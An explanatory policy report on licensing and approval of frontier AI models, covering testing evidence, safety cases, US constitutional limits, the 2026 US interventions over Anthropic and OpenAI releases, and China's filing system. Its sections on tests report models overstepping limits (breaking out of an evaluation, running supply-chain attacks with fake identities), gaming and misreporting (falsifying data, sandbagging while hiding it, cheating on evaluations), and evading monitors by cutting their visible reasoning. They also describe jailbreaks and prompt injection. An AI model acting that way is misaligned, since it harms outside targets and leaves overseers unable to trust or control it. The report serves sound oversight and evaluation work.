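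Finally, a failure may spread beyond one AI system, its users or its country. Carpenter and Ezell describe the potential risk from AI models as "highly diffusive and contagious". A drug, by contrast, mainly harms the people who take it. Some biological products can cause infections, but specialists know many of the warning signs. Approval in one country offers limited protection if a laboratory elsewhere builds the same AI model under weaker rules. Strict approval might even encourage laboratories to move to countries with weaker rules. Common international rules are therefore far more important for AI than for drugs.

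Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest of these obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules on testing, development and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

They propose learning from lighter rules first. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but the government could not block most medicines before sale until the 1930s. In AI, regulators could learn from registration and reporting rules which definitions work, and from incident reports and better tests which risks they can measure.

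This would help most with defining products and supervising companies. For instance, regulators applying the FRONTIER Act's rule on "substantial modification" could learn from real cases when a changed model needs a new review. Companies subject to reporting rules would also set up compliance departments, which would make it easier for a regulator to see what the companies are doing.

Learning would help less with unknown probabilities. It should work for harms that happen often enough to be counted, but for rare catastrophes, regulators would need something like the "surrogate endpoints" that the FDA accepts for many drugs. These are early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that stand in for what patients care about, such as living longer. Researchers can check whether shrinking tumours predict longer lives because they have the records of many cancer patients. There is no such record of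 AI catastrophes, so while a high score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge may well be a warning sign, nobody can confirm in the same way how much danger it indicates.

Countries can learn from each other by trying different rules, but those differences also let developers move somewhere laxer, which weakens protection against risks that spread. Carpenter and Ezell recognise this trade-off, but note that Europe's once weaker drug rules moved towards America's stricter ones. They also admit that the worst harms could leave no chance to recover and learn. Anyone who thinks such harms are likely has a reason to want approval to be required before regulators are ready to do it well.

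### Constitutional objections in the United States

An American court could strike down even a well-designed licensing requirement, because critics can argue that requiring a licence to release a model means requiring a licence to speak. Courts call government restrictions imposed before speech occurs "prior restraints", and are very suspicious of them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine this and other objections. They favour controls on dangerous AI, but advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment strongly protects AI.

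They expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model's help. They think model weights are probably different, since weights are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to express ideas to each other. They base this partly on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case about a licence requirement for encryption software. But that case does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

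Their main reply is that approval regulation can survive even if the First Amendment applies. Courts allow licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, the decisions are prompt, a court can review them, and the government must justify any refusal. An outright ban on publication faces a much harder test, which the Supreme Court set out in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. The government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher warn that a complete moratorium on AI development might come close to such a ban. The prohibition in the Ban Superintelligence Act is therefore probably riskier in court than its permits.

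The reply helps supporters of approval less than it first appears to, because these safeguards require the government to justify a refusal, whereas a full licensing system requires the company to prove that its product is safe. Salvador's suggestion that early requirements rely on general principles also fits badly with the need for clear standards. Lawmakers could require the company to provide the evidence, give the agency a deadline, and make the agency defend any refusal before a judge. That design would probably be much safer in court, but it would look more like a review with a waiting period than like the approval of a new drug. Supporters could keep the stricter licensing system only if courts decide that releasing a model isn't speech, or that the rule is "content-neutral", meaning that it doesn't single out particular topics or ideas.

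It may be hard to persuade a court that safety tests are content-neutral, because a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon plainly concerns what the model writes. If a court sees an approval rule as a restriction on content, the government must show that the rule is narrowly drafted to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think this is possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Restricting instructions for biological weapons resembles that case fairly closely. Some judges may find the danger of a model escaping human control too speculative, so an approval law that relies mainly on that danger would be easier to challenge.

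Another objection is that US agencies may lack the legal power to license AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. Two years later, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models and that a president could not safely create it by executive order, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly.

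The agency would then have to write its rules quickly enough for them to matter. White House review of a major proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. The agency would need separate permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies or people, and the steps Mark and Scher list for getting it add up to 268 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process.

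Exemptions would remove the public comment that Salvador counts on to find gaps in the safety requirements. Courts can also strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Shorter deadlines would be better than no public comment at all.

Mark and Scher think the constitutional right to due process poses little danger to an approval scheme, but they advise lawmakers to state when a developer becomes entitled to a fair procedure. If training and release need separate approvals, a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an authorised training run and then fail to get permission to release the model. The law should make clear from the start that approval to train does not guarantee approval to release.

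## What evidence an approver can get

Somebody has to produce evidence about a model, whether the company must prove that it is safe or the government must justify a refusal. Capability tests measure what the model can do, and safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past its protections. A safety case is a written argument, based on such results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

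### Capability tests

Evaluators can't let a model carry out a real attack, so they give it substitute tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September, describes a test with 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI set its warning level at 31 percent, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 56 percent, and it exceeded the warning level on three of four such tests. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treats it as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

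To test hacking ability, testers can build something closer to the real task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, lets models attack simulated company networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed all 32 steps of one simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. UK AISI also spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

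The prediction was wrong. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, so the result is weak evidence of how well they can break in from outside. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

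Success in a capability test shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the testers may have given poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes the measured ability, and OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound. Capability tests therefore give an official better grounds for refusing a model than for approving one.

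### Tests of safeguards

The Astra models attacked Zero Energy without the guardrails that the public versions have. Testers often switch protections off to measure a model's ability, so they must test separately whether the protections work. Protections usually include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and training that makes the model refuse them. Testers try to defeat both with "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model break its rules.

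UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the testers could bypass the protections of every system they examined, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, so an approver who insisted on unbreakable safeguards would have had to refuse them all.

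The realistic alternative is to require that breaking the safeguards take a minimum amount of effort. Nobody has established how many hours would be enough, and the answer can change after approval. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that allowed only one attempt would make both models look safer than they are against an attacker who can keep trying.

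### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before anyone applied them to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

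Suppose a company wants to offer a hypothetical Model M to the public from its own servers. One part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Model M |
|---|---|
| Claim | The release will not enable people without hacking skills to break into well-protected company networks |
| Argument | Model M cannot carry out such an attack even with its safeguards off, so it cannot do so for a customer |
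| Evidence | Model M failed in all 60 runs against a simulated network, although specialists had tried to improve its performance |
| Assumptions | The simulation is no harder than a real network; the testers drew out the model's full ability; the model did not fail on purpose; later updates will not make it better at hacking |

Setting the case out this way helps a reviewer find its weak points. Here the evidence doesn't quite support the claim, because the runs tested the model alone, and a customer working with the model might still succeed. The reviewer could ask for a trial in which novices attempt the attack with the model's help.

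In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument about cyberattacks. Given the Zero Energy results, a developer could still have tried this argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for either Astra model. Once a model has the dangerous ability, its developer must argue that safeguards will prevent misuse, which is harder to show because attackers adapt.

OpenAI relied on safeguards when it released Astra, which it had classed as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. The system card summarises these safeguards, but OpenAI kept some details in an internal report because they could help attackers. An approver would need to see that report to check whether the safeguards are adequate.

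In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed extending the method to the training of frontier models. A safety case for training would have to address harm during development, such as the incident in July when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It would also have to rely more on containment, because there is no finished model to test. OpenAI now encrypts saved versions of Astra, monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company, and requires new models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them.

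A safety case can be well argued and still omit a danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The developer also writes the case and wants it to succeed, so the reviewer should check the evidence supplied and also look for evidence against the claim.

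### How much a clean record proves

A developer may report that its model passed every test. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. Suppose the model has a probability p of failing on each run, and one run has no effect on another. The probability that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

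(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n runs less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million uses |
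|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 10,000 in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free runs. At $168 each, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $504 million.

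Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which puts its success rate on that test above about 78 percent with 95 percent confidence, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05.

Developers can test with fewer resources by replaying old work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra produce the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a safeguard without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none in its most severe category, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about 55 per million tasks, and the monitor may have missed some.

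The rule also works only if the test runs are a fair sample of real use, which they rarely are. If a model's behaviour depends mostly on the situation, 300 runs of one scenario may reveal little more than a handful would. Attackers make this worse by searching for the rare situations in which the model fails. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would cause. Someone who saw only the second set would have put the rate below 0.015 percent, although it was 0.17 percent under slightly different instructions.

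A developer might try to reduce the number of runs it needs by combining safeguards. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of uses and a monitor misses 1 percent of those cases, misbehavior goes undetected in 0.01 percent of uses, or 100 in a million. But this calculation holds only if the two failures are independent. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target and that a monitor was reading its written reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all, so an approver should ask what each monitor can see.

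### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, just as people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model recognised that it was in a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. When Apollo tested Astra a year later, the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, with so much recognition and so little testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

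Apollo's figures include only cases where the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true share may be higher. Models can also find clues that their testers overlooked. When UK AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

A model that recognizes a test might behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Building tests from real work reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In OpenAI's replay of employee tasks, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. When OpenAI compared only cases in which neither model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the improvement,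 although Astra may have recognized some tests without saying so.

For capability tests, the greater worry is "sandbagging", when a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did. The assumption in Model M's safety case that the model did not fail on purpose would therefore be very hard to verify for a model like Astra.

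### How scoring changes the result

Two evaluators can report very different abilities from the same runs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Cheating is common. In July, UK AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

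Refusals cause a similar problem. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions and a warning level of 80 percent. Astra answered 63 percent correctly, below the warning level, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI used the higher score, which is the cautious choice because a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. A developer that wanted to avoid stricter safeguards could have published only the lower score.

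Approvers can limit this discretion by fixing the scoring rules before the test and demanding the full transcripts afterwards. Transcripts also reveal faults in the test itself. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because early versions of the model had inferred from a label in the software that each question had only one correct answer.

### What government testers have found

Government testers in Britain and the United States depend on companies' cooperation to examine a model before release. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with UK AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing office, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under their agreement, CAISI evaluates OpenAI's models for abilities relevant to national security, including those useful for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. CAISI's predecessor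 and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

In July 2025 CAISI also began looking for security flaws in OpenAI's products. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and attacked the released version. The team found two flaws but at first thought nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on websites.

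UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release show how much a tester can learn and how uncertain the findings remain. The institute tested whether the model would attack outsiders to complete its task, looking in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which the model had already failed several times and seemed to have internet access by accident. Other AI models generated the simulated internet's responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

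GPT-6 Astra created fake identities, made useful contributions to win developers' trust and then submitted malicious code. OpenAI's system card reports this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a higher figure, which UK AISI published later. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. UK AISI presumably used different runs or counted attacks differently, so the 12 and 29.2 percent figures shouldn't be compared directly.

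Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. The result is much less alarming if the model attacks only when it correctly believes that its targets are fake. But UK AISI noted that other companies' models had mistaken parts of real environments for simulations before taking forbidden actions. More realistic tests would give better evidence but carry more risk. In another UK AISI exercise with live internet access, agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

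UK AISI had useful access to Astra, including its unedited reasoning in some tests. It found that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves less for a monitor to read. In long hacking tests, however, the institute expected to rely on summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80 percent of them were missing. It also lacked the time to complete its tests of whether Astra can evade monitors while working as an agent. Apollo had three days in total and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

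The June 2026 executive order allows longer access, up to 30 days, but this would help only if testers have enough skilled people to use it. UK AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, but few governments have built up similar expertise. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions.

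Outsiders may have to wait for test results even when the testing takes place before release. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, the institute published its Zero Energy findings about two weeks after the model went on sale.

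## How informal approval worked in the United States and China

In June 2026, the American government twice restricted who could use a new frontier model, although no law requires developers to get permission before releasing one. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning government control over releases that works like a licence. The result is similar in China, where the rules call for companies to file documents about their AI services, but in practice a company can't launch until its filing is complete.

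### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from general release and set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition for cyber defence (Lee, 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing, so officials were already influencing who could use the model a month before any executive order on the subject.

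The White House then drafted an order that invited developers to share new models with the government up to 90 days before release. The draft contained no penalties and ruled out licensing. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but in the hours before the ceremony his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned him to pass on Silicon Valley's objections, and Trump called off the signing. He said the next morning that the order "gets in the way" and that America was leading China.

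Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical version of the order, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main change cut the review from 90 days to 30. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger thezvi called this an improvement because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

Under Executive Order 14409, developers can ask officials to assess an unfinished model and can give the government up to 30 days of access before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. Developers can also help officials choose those partners. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents these measures as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America ahead in AI.

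In the Federal Register text, the order's bar on compulsory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Agencies can still use powers that Congress gave them earlier, which section 5 expressly preserves.

The voluntary process also had gaps from the start. Neil Chilson pointed out that officials had no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered, or for giving their views on which partners should receive it. He worried that they could use these gaps to favor some companies over others. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that the secrecy would keep the rules even from laboratory staff, most of whom have no security clearance. He also doubted that the intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer.

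### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

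The Commerce Department issued the directive under export control law, which can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

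Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the other models the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If that is right, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from this particular technique. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and the government published no evaluation to compare with its results.

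The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes the directive harder to understand, since the old safeguards had prompted it.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The models had therefore been under a literal licence requirement for 18 days. It applied only to access by foreigners, but it worked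 as a ban for a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards before a broad release, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It would also provide staff and computing power for government tests. Lutnick treated at least some commitments of this kind as conditions, much as a regulator often does when granting a licence. According to DW, he said in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several steps, including proactively finding and dealing with security problems.

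### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off the market. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to start with a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

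OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 organisations. The company wrote publicly, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The memo describes a much stronger role for officials, and Altman had little reason to exaggerate that role to his own employees.

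OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI accepted the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company announced that night that the public launch would follow on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that all the testing and meetings were voluntary.

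OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

Lutnick himself had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The post is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it looks, though critics could cite it as an admission. Fable needed approval because it was under export controls at the time, while GPT-5.6 was under no legal restriction.

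The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 affected its public release, when OpenAI's trusted partners already had the model. The 30 days in the executive order apply before a model reaches trusted partners. The order sets no limit on the wait between partner access and public release, so a longer delay would not have broken it either.

### The framework that nobody published

Both interventions happened before the administration had finished designing the voluntary process. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete and had met its deadline, The Next Web reported. The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026).

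The administration did not plan to publish the AI framework. The order classifies the process for testing cyber capabilities, but not the framework as a whole. An official said the White House would not necessarily share something widely just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Publishing the deadlines, the method for choosing partners and the way to contest a decision wouldn't help anyone break into a computer, so the reasons for keeping the tests secret don't apply to them.

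Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that it was still unpublished. Later that month, the president and six companies signed a separate voluntary accord that relies on the companies' own controls and outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the other direction, towards what the president called "self-policing".

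### How well the charge of licensing holds up

This could be called licensing because officials tested the models and decided who could use them and when everyone else could. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of required tests and the power to refuse the next step. In June, companies had reason to think the government had both.

Anthropic could not refuse the directive because it was a legal order, whereas OpenAI had received only a request and could have refused. Nobody knows what would have happened if either company had openly defied the government, since neither did. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best models off the market with a few hours' notice or less, and it had no assurance that the department would not do the same to GPT-5.6.

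Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate. Fortune (2026) reported that it relied heavily on federal contracts, had recently been valued at $965 billion and was preparing to go public. Investors would be wary of a company whose main product the government might switch off again. The Congressional Research Service had warned that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, but the largest developers are unlikely to decline under pressures like these.

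Anthropic says it worked with the American government and UK AISI to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the episode shows that cooperation did not protect a release. It is weak support for the conclusion of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that companies which don't submit to testing will probably face retaliation. There is better evidence of retaliation in an earlier dispute over a defence contract, after which the Defense Department tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Both episodes give developers a reason to keep officials happy.

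The criteria are the weakest part of the process. The government published neither a test that Fable had failed nor one that it later passed. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. UK AISI's tests support this argument, since its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.

Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft has four measures:

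- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A scale like this would give officials a stated basis for acting, which a company could then dispute. But the companies drafting the scale make the models that officials would judge by it, so a government would need to check it before relying on it.

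There was also no clear way to appeal. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind such controls, exempts decisions made under it from most of the law that normally governs challenges to federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but a lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than the 18 days Anthropic spent negotiating.

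"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July. It's less certain that the term describes a lasting system, because the evidence comes from two companies over about four weeks, before the framework existed. Since then, outsiders have had no way to tell whether a company staged a release out of its own caution or because the White House asked it to.

### Two critics with different remedies

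In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to a president holding this power alone and in secret.

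The Center gives examples of what could go wrong. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Or they could demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release. The Center does not claim that any of this has happened, but under an unpublished process, the public might never find out if it did.

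The Center wants Congress to write a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily. The law would require disclosure, provide for court review and possibly let Congress overrule the decision.

The Cato Institute objects to any vetting of AI releases because it expects an agency with power over them to become political and to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. It thinks this danger is greater for AI than for drugs because people use AI to express ideas. But it considers informal approval worse than an "FDA for AI", because a formal agency would at least have to give technical reasons and let companies contest them.

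Cato also ends by asking Congress for a process set out in law, limited to significant risks and with checks on the regulators. This is hard to reconcile with its opposition to vetting, because responding to a dangerous model requires some power to restrict it. The two think tanks disagree about how often the government should intervene, but they want similar protections when it does. Anthropic took much the same position on the night it switched Fable off, saying that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

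### China's filing system

China began by regulating algorithms that recommend content, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Under rules in force since March 2022, a provider must file its algorithm if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider submits a description of the service, the type of algorithm and its own assessment of the risks. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship.

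Formally, this is registration. The provider must file within ten working days of launch. The CAC then has 30 working days to issue a filing number if the documents are complete, or to explain why they are not. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, Carnegie Endowment, 2022) found that companies must give officials details such as the data sets behind an algorithm, while the public sees only a short summary.

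The rules became stricter with generative AI. An April 2023 draft would have required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a service to the public. The final Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, no longer state that the assessment must come before launch, but they still require an assessment and a filing from services that can influence public opinion. In practice, officials have applied this requirement to most public chatbots. Research and services not offered to the public in mainland China are exempt.

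Informal approval worked as permission in the case of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. Baidu presented it in March 2023 but limited access for months. The company opened it to everyone on 31 August, at about the time several Chinese companies received clearance.

Today a company applies to the CAC's office in its province, which examines the application before the national office makes the final decision. The company submits its safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can also prompt the model themselves. A business that builds an app on an approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

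A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 gives the criteria. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination and violations of privacy. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. The company then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

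The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer. The second requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. A national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025.

These tests mostly cover the content a model produces. The 31 risks don't include the ability to break into computer networks or help build a biological weapon, which are the main concerns of American and British testers. A completed filing is therefore good evidence that a chatbot follows China's content rules, but weak evidence that its underlying model is safe in the sense used in most frontier AI laws.

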